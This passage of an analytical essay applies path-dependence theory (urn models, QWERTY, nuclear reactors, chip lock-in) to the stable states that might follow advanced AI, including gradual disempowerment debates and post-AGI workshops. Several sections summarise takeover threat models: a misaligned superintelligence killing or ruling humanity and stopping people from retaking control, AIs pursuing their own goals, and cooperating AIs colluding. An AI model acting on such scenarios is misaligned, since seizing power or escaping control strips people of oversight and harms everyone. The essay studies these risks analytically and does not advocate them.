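Until one technology leads by 11 adoptions, each new adoption is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the model, therefore treats the lead as a random walk between two barriers. If the technologies start level, the walk takes an average of 121 adoptions to reach a barrier.

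| A's lead in users | Chance that A takes over | Payment needed for an A-lover to choose B | Payment needed for a B-lover to choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | more than 10 | none |
| 5 | 73% | more than 15 | none |
| 10 | 95% | more than 20 | none |
| 11 | 100% | more than 21 | more than 1 |
| 100 | 100% | more than 110 | more than 90 |

Arthur thought that ordinary taxes and subsidies would struggle to undo lock-in, and the size of the payments helps to explain why. At a lead of 11, a government could keep B in use by paying B-lovers slightly more than 1 unit each. At a lead of 100, it would have to pay them more than 90 each. Acting early costs less, but it may be too soon for anyone to know which technology deserves the help. Writers on technology call this problem the Collingridge dilemma.

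The market can also settle on the worse technology. Suppose each adoption of B adds 2 to its value, while each adoption of A still adds 1. After 100 adoptions of B, even an A-lover would get 210 from it, compared with 120 from A after 100 adoptions of A. But if the first 11 arrivals all happen to be A-lovers, B-lovers will start to choose A as well, and B will never improve. Across all possible sequences of arrivals, A takes over in about one run in 200.

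When two technologies start together, luck seldom outweighs a large difference in quality. Luck more often decides between close rivals, where choosing the worse one loses proportionally less value. A technology that arrives late has a harder time competing. If A already has 1,000 users, someone who prefers A would choose a new technology with no users only if its own merits were worth more than 1,020 to them.

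These users look only at the present. If they also guess what others will do, their guesses can make one technology win sooner. David points out that a technology may win because buyers expect it to, and Arthur found that such expectations can strengthen lock-in.

### When the order of events matters

Three red draws and one black leave the urn with four red balls and two black, whatever the order of the draws. Page therefore says the urn is not path-dependent. He keeps that term for processes in which the order of events can matter, and calls a process "phat-dependent" (an anagram of "path") if only the collection of past events matters. Both kinds of process are path-dependent in the usual, wider sense.

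In Arthur's model, whether order matters depends on what counts as an event. Suppose 11 people prefer technology A and 11 prefer B. If the two kinds arrive alternately, each technology gets 11 users. If everyone who prefers A arrives first, A gets all 22, so the order of arrivals matters. But in a record of purchases alone, the next choice depends on how many people have already bought each technology, and on nothing else about the sequence.

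A late reform can make up for lost time if the outcome depends only on how many events of each kind have occurred. If their order also matters, a reform that might have worked earlier may fail once an industry has organised itself around a technology.

Page also separates effects on the next few outcomes from effects on the long run. Suppose that in each decade a country open to trade has a 10 per cent chance of closing, and a closed one has a 20 per cent chance of opening. After one decade, a country that started open is 70 percentage points more likely to be open than one that started closed. After a century the gap is about 3 points, and each country's chance of being open is approaching 67 per cent, regardless of how it started.

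According to the ergodic theorem, the starting point of a system has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run if the system has a finite number of states, the probabilities of moving between them stay fixed, and every state is reachable from every other. Page thinks social scientists neglect this result. Anyone who claims that an early event will matter forever has to say which condition fails. Writers who expect AGI to make an outcome permanent are in effect claiming that some states would become unreachable. But Page acknowledges that in a system with very many states, the effect of the starting point may take so long to fade that the long run doesn't matter in practice.

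### Why increasing returns are not enough

Page shows that increasing returns and path dependence do not imply each other, though many writers treat them as the same thing. In one of his urn models, drawing a ball of either colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, but brown gains so much more from each draw than maroon that it always takes over. He suggests that cars followed this pattern. Electric cars outsold petrol cars at first, and both benefited from growing production and better supply networks. But petrol was easy to carry in a can to the farms where many Americans lived, so Page thinks petrol would win almost every time if history ran again.

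He gives another example with five people, numbered 1 to 5, and two kinds of typewriter at $5 each. Person 1 values a typewriter of either kind at $2, person 2 at $4, and so on up to $10 for person 5. Everyone values a kind by $2 more for each person who already owns one. Persons 3, 4 and 5 will buy the first kind right away. Person 2 will buy it after one sale, and person 1 after two. The same is true of the second kind, so everybody ends up owning both. The order of sales doesn't affect the final outcome, despite the increasing returns.

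The result changes if buying one typewriter makes the other less attractive, because people have money for only one or patience to learn only one. Page concludes that this exclusion causes the path dependence in such cases, and that increasing returns only strengthen it. By his argument, a claim that AI will create path dependence has to show what a system's spread would crowd out, as well as that the system improves as more people use it.

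### Did the typewriter keyboard lock in by accident?

David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, arrived at it around 1872 while trying to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and rivals with other mechanisms were appearing. One rival keyboard put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, where a typist's fingers rest, because those ten letters are enough to write over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without metal arms began to offer QWERTY too.

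David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which developed in the late 1880s on QWERTY machines. Employers wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that employers already owned. By then manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn them, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. David concludes that the industry standardised on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cites wartime US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival keyboard and repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

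The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. They tracked down the Navy study and described it again in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours of practice, a gain of 75 per cent. Eighteen others, who had more training on QWERTY, gained 28 per cent. But the experimenters measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. One later expert reported that Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, had run the experiment himself.

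That expert, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. With further practice, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

This criticism greatly weakens the claim that the market chose the wrong keyboard, but it does less to weaken the claim that the market could have chosen another. If several keyboards were about equally good, an early lead could still have determined which one won, as in Arthur's model. Needing a hundred hours of practice just to recover one's old speed is also a strong reason not to switch.

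Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, dispute that QWERTY's design was an accident. Typewriters were most likely to jam when someone typed two letters in a row whose metal arms hung next to each other. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have done this 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine. Sholes therefore had a good engineering reason for his design, but that reason disappeared as other mechanisms solved the jamming problem. It explains how QWERTY began much better than why it stayed.

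Laboratory evidence favours the sceptics. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in 2009 how likely people in experimental markets were to stay with an inferior product, and found no cases of it. But an experiment can hardly reproduce the years of practice on one keyboard that David thought held QWERTY in place. QWERTY remains a reasonable example of a convention that is hard to abandon, though a poor example of a market stuck with something bad.

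### The light-water reactor

Nuclear power is a case with larger stakes. Most power reactors use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that this light-water design came to dominate even though specialists considered it inferior to others. The US Navy had adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily, so it had a long lead when electricity companies began to buy reactors. *Pressuring light water*, in Nuclear Engineering International, supports much of this account, noting that in the first years of civilian nuclear power gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, and that light water was chosen largely for non-technical reasons.

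It is harder to show that the alternatives were better, because the world has far more experience with light-water reactors than with their rivals, and a design that has rarely been built may have flaws nobody has found yet. Britain persisted with gas cooling, with discouraging results. Construction of its Dungeness B station began in 1965, and the station first supplied power in 1983. Canada's heavy-water reactors, however, have run for decades, so light water's dominance was never complete.

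The early event here was also a deliberate choice, unlike a chance draw from an urn. A powerful buyer made it for its own purposes, and electricity companies inherited the consequences. If something similar happens with AI, the decisive early users may be armed forces or a few large companies whose needs differ from everyone else's.

### Institutions and critical junctures

Political scientists took up these ideas because laws and public bodies often outlast the reasons for creating them. In *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (2000), Paul Pierson argues that political development has the features of an increasing-returns process, in which timing and sequence matter, small events can have large consequences, and some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse.

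Page uses an example from Jacob Hacker's work on American health insurance. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal created public pensions but no national health insurance. During the Second World War, the government stopped firms from raising wages but let them offer better benefits, so employers competed for workers by paying for their medical care. Unions and employees came to expect this, and the health care industry developed with firms as its customers. Each step made a public system harder to introduce. Page stresses that this involved more than increasing returns, because the wartime rules closed off some choices and the employer schemes then crowded out others.

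Politics may be even more prone to lock-in than markets, because citizens cannot switch constitutions one at a time as customers can switch to a better keyboard. The winners of one political contest can also write rules that favour them in the next.

Pierson and others call the decisive periods critical junctures. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define them as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. On this definition, a critical juncture can end with nothing changed because the people involved chose to keep things as they were. Historians who start from a great change and work backwards will always find a turning point but overlook the crises in which a similar change was possible and did not happen.

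Some people describe the present as a critical juncture for AI. To support this claim, they would have to show that different choices now would lead to lasting differences, and that the same choices would matter less if made later.

### Do historical effects really last for centuries?

Many studies try to measure such effects. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell studied the mita, under which the Spanish colonial government forced communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines from 1573 to 1812. Dell compared places just inside its boundary with places just outside, and found that household consumption today is about 25 per cent lower inside. She attributes part of the gap to differences in land ownership and to fewer roads.

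Other persistence studies compare whole regions or countries without a sharp boundary, and the economist Morgan Kelly doubts many of them because neighbouring places tend to be alike. If 100 villages lie in two valleys, and one valley is both richer and more Catholic, a standard calculation may count the villages as 100 separate pieces of evidence that religion affects wealth, when there are really little more than two.

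In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals that used a historical variable to explain modern data. He replaced the historical variable with random patterns in which nearby places had similar values, as they do on real maps. In most of the studies, these patterns often fitted the modern data better than the historical variable had. When he replaced the modern data with random patterns instead, the historical variable could still appear to explain them.

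This shows that many published results are much weaker evidence than they appear to be, though the distant past may still have an effect. A boundary like Dell's helps because places on either side should be alike in most other ways. But if a boundary follows mountains or old provinces, the same problem can return.

Even a sound result of this kind does not establish lock-in. A 25 per cent gap two centuries after abolition is large, but better roads and schools could presumably reduce it. Persistence studies can show that an early event still matters, but they rarely measure how hard its effect would be to undo.

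### Chips, software and the direction of AI research

AI research may itself be path dependent. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than their rivals. Her main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. Researchers had worked out the central methods by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly. Graphics chips, developed for video games, ran them faster. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they had trained on two graphics cards.

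The history of neural networks supports Hooker's point about timing, but it is weaker evidence that the wrong idea can win permanently, since neural networks lost for decades and then prevailed. A proper test of her claim would need ideas that never found suitable hardware, and without that hardware we can say little about how well they would have worked.

Competition between chip makers is easier to study. Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its graphics chips, in 2007. Researchers wrote their programs with it, other researchers built on those programs, and students learned it because employers used it. This resembles David's account of typists and typewriters. It also passes Page's test, because engineers who spend months tuning code for one company's chips cannot spend those months on another's.

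Evidence suggests that switching chip suppliers is difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for training. Huawei's chips and the connections between them were also weaker, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from switching itself.

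Anthropic runs its model Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and each needs its own adjustments. The company's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes two faults on Google's chips. In August 2025 a faulty setting occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Engineers also found that a hidden error in the software that translates programs for those chips could make Claude miss the most likely next word. Such faults are hard to trace because the same model can work well on one company's chips and badly on another's.

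But buyers can overcome these costs. Google has designed its own AI chips for over a decade and trains its Gemini models on them. Anthropic had enough money and skilled engineers to support three kinds of chip at once. Shared software such as PyTorch helps smaller users somewhat, because it lets researchers describe a calculation without writing separate instructions for each chip. Nvidia's competitor AMD also offers tools that convert CUDA programs to run on its chips. In terms of Arthur's model, these tools let a newcomer share some of the benefits of the leader's past adoptions.

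Large firms therefore seem able to overcome Nvidia's lead, though doing so is expensive. A deeper form of lock-in may come from a strength that the competing chips share. Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's AI chips are all especially good at multiplying large tables of numbers, because today's neural networks spend most of their time on this. Buyers can therefore change supplier and still favour the same family of research ideas. AI that writes code well may make it cheaper to move a program from one of these chips to another, but it would help much less with an idea that needs a kind of chip nobody makes.

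## Which stable states might follow advanced AI?

Early choices can determine the long-run outcome only if society could settle into more than one stable state. Writers on AI mostly discuss five candidates: extinction or rule by misaligned AI, a single dominant power, competition that no one controls, a balance among many powers, and a free society that keeps its institutions. Only extinction is certain to last. Arguments that the others would be stable depend on who would want to change them and whether they could.

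### Extinction or rule by misaligned AI

AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that the people who build or use it don't share. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would be misaligned and would kill everyone. Human extinction would be permanent without anything to maintain it. If people survived under such a system, its rule would last as long as it could keep its power stations and chip factories running and stop people from retaking control. A conflict between AIs or a fault shared by every copy of one system could end that rule, but people might not benefit.

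Loss of control can be hard to recognise because the number of automated decisions doesn't show whether people could take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. It therefore counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By this test, a country could let machines run its hospitals, courts and railways without being disempowered, as long as it could still take those jobs back.

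### A single dominant power

A government, a company or a small group with the best AI might defeat or absorb all its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with one decision-making agency at the top a singleton. Its control of force would keep it in power, especially if machines replaced soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. It might also find ways to make itself permanent. But it could still fall to a disputed succession, a split among its leaders, a rival that caught up or its own AI.

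Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks power is more likely to end up with a few people than with nobody. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that a future in which everybody loses power even though AI obeys its owners is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes the piece as rough notes written after a couple of days' reading, so the number is little more than an opinion.

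Some people want a dominant authority because they fear uncontrolled competition. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects AIs that pursue their own goals to end up in anarchy by default. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs that would restrain selfish ones, much as the state restrains citizens in Hobbes's *Leviathan*. But he warns that the group could collude, concentrate power or fail all at once. Trying to prevent anarchy could therefore produce a dominant power that nobody chose.

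### Competition that no one controls

In this candidate state, companies, countries and AIs compete so hard that none can put people first. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues (2024) wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". The state would persist because anyone who slowed down would lose ground to those who didn't. An enforceable agreement or a victory by one competitor could end it. Uncontrolled competition might therefore be a stage on the way to a dominant power rather than a stable state.

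*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how such competition could harm people. It starts from the question of why societies serve their members, and its argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI or a plot by AIs or people.

### How gradual disempowerment would work

Economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they have depended on people. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this encouraged governments to provide schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Ideas and customs also need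 people to pass them on, so a creed that destroyed its followers would usually disappear with them.

AI could remove the need for people. In the economy, machines would replace workers and then the people who make business decisions. In a simplified projection from one paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so high wages in the early years would be poor evidence that wages will stay high.

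Economic models differ on whether wages must collapse. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), as automation nears completion, labour income shrinks because fewer tasks need people, but it grows as AI makes the remaining workers more productive and the rest of the economy expands. If the loss of tasks reduces labour income by 10 per cent a year and the other two effects add 6 per cent, labour income falls by about 4 per cent a year towards zero, but if they add 12 per cent, it grows. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income falls to about 40 per cent when few new kinds of work appear and recovers to about 60 per cent when many do.

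A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' earnings. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to rentier states, which are funded by oil and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the public. If machines also did the work of the police and army, there would be no officers or soldiers to refuse an order to fire, and the government could use surveillance to stop protests before they formed. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised politicians on which to pass.

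In culture, people may turn to AI for stories, advice and company because it is cheap, patient and always available. As more of social life passed through AI, people would lose more by avoiding it. Ideas could then spread because AIs reproduce them easily, whether or not they benefit people. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Some of those models, made by other companies, would take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

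This can happen without people becoming poor. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also lose their basic freedoms or the means to live. Its example of the relative kind is Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate art and reach a wider audience than ever but have little influence over the countries around them.

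### How pressure spreads between economy, state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state may not correct a harmful economy, because one system can harm another as easily as protect it. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to sway governments and public attitudes for decades. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from the economy but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. If it regulates culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they think.

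In a simple model of this argument, the three systems stop serving people altogether only if all three stop needing them. Each system has a score for how well it serves people, starting at 1. The score is 0.4 if the system itself needs people, plus 0.6 times the average score of the other two. If only the economy stops needing people, its score falls to 0.46. The scores of state and culture fall to 0.77, although both need people as much as before. This is the spread that the paper describes. But the other two systems also keep the economy's score above zero. If all three stop needing people, every score falls to zero, because each is then only 0.6 times the average of the other two.

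So links between systems spread both damage and protection, and the outcome depends on how many systems lose their own incentive to serve people. Davidson makes a similar point when he asks why three systems that start out good wouldn't keep one another good. The calculation also has no hysteresis, so all the scores would return to 1 if the economy needed people again. The claim that disempowerment would be irreversible therefore needs a further assumption, such as that machine-run security forces can stop people from regaining their old position.

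The best evidence for the first link, from need to good treatment, comes from rentier states, and it is mixed. Many oil-rich countries are autocracies. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969, and it kept them. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. This suggests that institutions can outlive the need that produced them. This is limited comfort, because Norway's government still needed Norwegians as teachers, soldiers and civil servants.

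A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site, complained that the paper offers too few concrete scenarios and empirical claims. The criticism is fair, because the paper describes incentives without estimating how strong they are, and a strong habit of looking after people might outweigh a weak incentive to neglect them.

### Would AI that obeys its users prevent this?

Much of the debate concerns a world in which developers have solved alignment, at least in the sense that each AI faithfully serves the person or organisation it works for. Davidson argues that people would then keep their economic power. Their wages might vanish, but they would still own the companies and could have AI invest for them. If AIs earned wages, competition among copies would push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax whatever was left. Because people would still be the ones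 spending money, they would also decide which films, friendships and ideas AI produced.

Jan Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the king's name, though the king has no say over it and can't spend it. The authority descends from offices that gathered customs duties for medieval kings, who could spend the money. Another reply was that a society that lives entirely on capital has more to lose from one theft or one bad law, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

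A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament defeated Charles I in war and had him beheaded, and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament. Later kings gave way partly because they knew this history. If power usually changes hands this way, the comparison supports the older fear of a violent takeover more than the newer fear of a slow drift.

On culture, Kulveit argued that consumer demand offers weak protection, because culture shapes what consumers want. He noted that anonymous accounts run by people with very little money can influence what Elon Musk believes. Davidson answered that people would own the AIs that produce culture, and that ideas which made their holders much less capable would tend to die out as those holders lost influence. But ownership protects the owners more than the audience, since companies already make money from material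 that people later regret consuming.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether political leaders and company heads would lose power too. Davidson doubts that a few dozen of them, with truthful superintelligent advisers, would compete until they had all lost power, because they would see it coming and be few enough to reach a deal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a related argument. Duvenaud partly agrees, accepting that AIs serving one person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for their principals' sake.

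The paper replies that a good adviser cannot always rescue a client from a bad situation. Suppose several countries are in an arms race and each has a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, but they might also compete to make threats that can't be withdrawn, or reject a power-sharing treaty because each suspects that the complicated terms will later ruin its own side. Much therefore depends, according to the paper, on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets cleverer at once.

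Davidson expects these leaders to face one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. But cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the advantage from racing alone grows. Suppose two powers each gain 3 a year if both show restraint and 1 if both race. A power that races alone gains 5 for one year, after which both race for ever. Restraint is then the better choice if each power values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. If racing alone brought a gain of 20 in that first year, each power would have to value next year's gains at nearly 90 per cent of this year's. And if a head start meant permanent victory, the other power would have no chance to retaliate later.

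Leaders may also care little about the distant future. One of the paper's authors imagines someone who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI do as it pleases afterwards. Davidson tries to strengthen the case by arguing that one country's AI can't check another's without inspecting its code and training data, and that no country would open these to an inspector it hadn't first inspected.

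Davidson also questions whether AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. He suggests two basins of attraction. If AIs are aligned well enough to do honest alignment research, they will improve their successors, which will do even better research. If they aren't, the research fails, and the danger becomes the familiar one of AI that seeks power. Gradual disempowerment would then be most plausible in a narrow region between the two. But this argument covers only misalignment between an AI and its user. Kulveit and colleagues are equally worried about AI that faithfully serves a ministry or corporation whose interests differ from the public's.

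So most of the dispute is about whether anyone would keep power. Davidson accepts that the same pressures could leave most people without influence while a small elite kept theirs. For people outside that elite, the two outcomes may differ little.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the theory counts only feedback that makes matters worse, and depicts a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people who expect to lose their jobs or their influence may strike, organise or elect a government that restricts AI, and fear of AGI could cause upheaval before AGI exists. This is a gap in the theory, since a theory of stability has to include the forces that resist change. But resistance works partly because governments and employers need the people who resist. A general strike achieves little if machines do the work, so opposition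 would probably matter most in the early years.

### Can good values survive competition?

Even if people kept control of AI, considerate people might lose to ruthless ones. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examined this worry in a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He separates several versions of it to find the hardest. According to notes by Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, one version is that aligned AI may be at a disadvantage because it takes longer to develop or works more slowly, and another is that competition may leave every party worse off.

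Better technology or a treaty might solve those problems. The hardest problem is that good values may be a disadvantage in themselves. Carlsmith contrasts them with "locusts", beings that want only to turn all available resources into more of themselves. Unlike locusts, a civilisation that cares about beauty has to devote resources to it, and one that refuses to cause suffering has to give up some profitable cruelty.

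The usual reply is that people with good values could copy the locusts' strategy and enjoy the proceeds later. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The locusts' wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other group's grows by 9 per cent because it spends a little as it goes. The second group owns 29 per cent of the total after a century and 1 per cent after five centuries. If it had postponed all its spending, it would still own half. But some values don't allow postponement. People who want to prevent suffering, for example, cannot cause a great deal of it for five centuries and make up for it afterwards.

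Losing share may matter less than it sounds, because after a century the kinder group is still about 5,500 times as rich as when it started, which is plenty for a good life. It can ignore the locusts if it can defend what it owns, but if they can simply take its property, a 29 per cent share may be no safer than 1 per cent. How much the loss matters therefore depends largely on whether future weapons favour attack or defence. It also depends on how long the growth lasts, because the shares stop changing once everything within reach has an owner.

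Competition might also produce good values. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists a talk on "When does competition lead to recognisable values?" by Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, at the second of the workshops on life after AGI. Under fierce competition, many animals evolved to care for their young, play and cooperate. But these animals grow up slowly and depend on one another. An AI that can copy itself in a minute doesn't need to raise its copies, so parental love, at least, may give it no advantage.

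### A balance among many powers

Several countries, companies or groups of AIs might keep one another in check. Fear of retaliation would help maintain this balance, as would technology that favours defence over attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, because each could sabotage a rival's project. A secret breakthrough or an alliance of several powers against the rest could upset the balance.

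A balance between states doesn't guarantee that they treat their own citizens well. At the first workshop, Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe on how competition sometimes forces states to treat them badly. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI followed with a direct rebuttal, arguing that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare. That is encouraging for a world dominated by the United States and China. But two states can watch each other more easily than twenty can, and his argument doesn't cover a world where a company or a third country has caught up.

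### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty survives only where state and society are both strong. They call a state that overpowers society a Despotic Leviathan. They call a state too weak to keep order an Absent Leviathan, under which people are dominated by warlords, clans or rigid customs. The corridor between the two is where a Shackled Leviathan can exist, a state that can enforce the law and that the public can restrain.

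In an earlier paper they modeled the idea mathematically as a contest in which state and society each invest in power. The model has three kinds of attractor state: weak, despotic and inclusive. If one side starts far ahead, the other gives up and invests little. If they start close together, each keeps investing because the other does, and both grow strong. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In this model, a free society is an attractor state only for countries where the two sides start fairly evenly matched.

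Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier apply the corridor to AGI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), and fear that AGI could push a country out on either side. A government with AGI could watch and control its citizens more closely than any before it. If AGI instead spread quickly to companies, criminals and private groups, the state might lose the ability to govern them, and then its legitimacy. Keeping powerful AI in government hands lowers the risk that the state becomes too weak to govern but raises the risk that it controls its citizens too closely, and releasing it to everyone does the reverse.

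Bullock, Hammond and Krier describe the danger at three levels of government. Automation could remove the discretion that individual officials now use, as when a benefits officer overlooks a late form. Agencies could turn into large automated systems that few people understand. Governments might no longer be able to learn what citizens want from elections and public consultations, for instance if AI flooded these with messages. The remedies Bullock and his colleagues propose include technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with real human oversight, and rules that officials can revise as the technology changes.

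Measuring where a country stands is difficult. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to score the power of state and society through history. The results resemble those in *The Narrow Corridor*: Britain stays inside the corridor, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave it for state dominance. But the models were probably trained on text about the book, so agreement with it is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. The paper also describes Congo's state as strengthening under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, although Mobutu took full power only in 1965.

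A society stays free, then, because its public is strong enough to restrain the government. Some people hope AI can strengthen the public. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Supercooperation' workshop takeaways* (2026) describes Team Mirai, a Japanese party that lets citizens report problems through an AI chatbot and tries to turn those conversations into law. But if the gradual disempowerment argument is right, the public's strength came largely from strikes, taxes and military service, which better consultation can't replace. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that a more democratic state is more vulnerable if AI distorts its voters' culture.

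### What the workshops asked and concluded

Duvenaud, Kulveit, Nora Ammann and Raymond Douglas organised the first workshop on these questions on 14 July 2025, alongside a machine-learning conference. The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), asked what roles people could play after AGI and "which positive equilibria are stable, if any".

The speakers gave very different answers. Richard Ngo expected future beings to differ enormously in power and intelligence, and proposed the relationship between parent and child as a model. That model is attractive but limited, since parents love their children partly because of evolution, and children grow up to be their parents' equals. Tianyi Qiu presented experiments on how language models and people can reinforce each other's beliefs until one belief becomes fixed. Beatrice Erkers described two futures. In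 one, countries coordinate to limit AI that acts independently, and in the other, many groups develop technology without a central authority.

Participants at the post-AGI workshop did not agree on a stable state that would be good for people. In Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud says he had hoped to make more people realise that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there", but worried that a day of expert talks would suggest the opposite. In the organisers' summary, he describes the best plan others have proposed as asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold. Someone with more faith in property rights, such as Davidson, would find this plan less alarming.

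A second workshop followed in San Diego in December 2025. One participant wrote afterwards that nobody had good answers yet, though people were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the question. The programme for the third, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, still included the question of whether any equilibria "preserve non-competitive human values" (*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, 2026). The planned talks were more specific, with Paul Christiano due to describe "a typical, reasonably-good future" and David Krueger the mechanics of pausing AGI.

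### Are there only two or three attractors?

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a co-founder of the Consilience Project, reduces the possible futures to three. He argues that powerful technology in the hands of competing groups leads towards catastrophe, and that a central authority strong enough to prevent catastrophe leads towards dystopia. He calls any future that avoids both the "third attractor". In it, people would have to coordinate well enough to prevent disasters without giving anyone unchecked power.

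This is a useful test for proposals. Anyone who suggests a world body to control AI should explain what would restrain that body, and anyone who suggests releasing AI to everyone should explain who would stop someone from using it to engineer a plague. But Schmachtenberger defines the third attractor by what it avoids, so many different societies would qualify, including some that might last only a decade. He also doesn't show that any of them would be an attractor in the strict sense.

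Andy Williams proposes a simpler division in an unreviewed preprint. He argues that the outcome depends on whether centralised AI comes first or a decentralised collective intelligence, in which many people and machines reason together. For him to be right, whichever arrives first would have to shut out the other, as one typewriter had to crowd out its rival in Page's example. Williams would also need to show that mixtures are unstable. Today's AI companies are centralised, but they train their models on text from millions of people and sell access to rivals and critics, so a mixture is at least possible for a while.

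The number of attractors depends on what one measures. Suppose that either people or machines make decisions, that power is either concentrated or dispersed, and that each of these outcomes is stable. If the two questions are independent, there are four attractor states. Ten such questions would give 1,024. Links between the questions reduce the number, because some combinations don't last. Acemoglu and Robinson's model has three attractors, but one that included several countries, or AI with its own interests, could have more. Society might also cycle between openness and repression, in which case the cycle itself would be the attractor. Assuming two or three attractors is a reasonable way to organise a discussion, but nobody has derived that number for a world with AGI.

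### What a demonstration of stability would need

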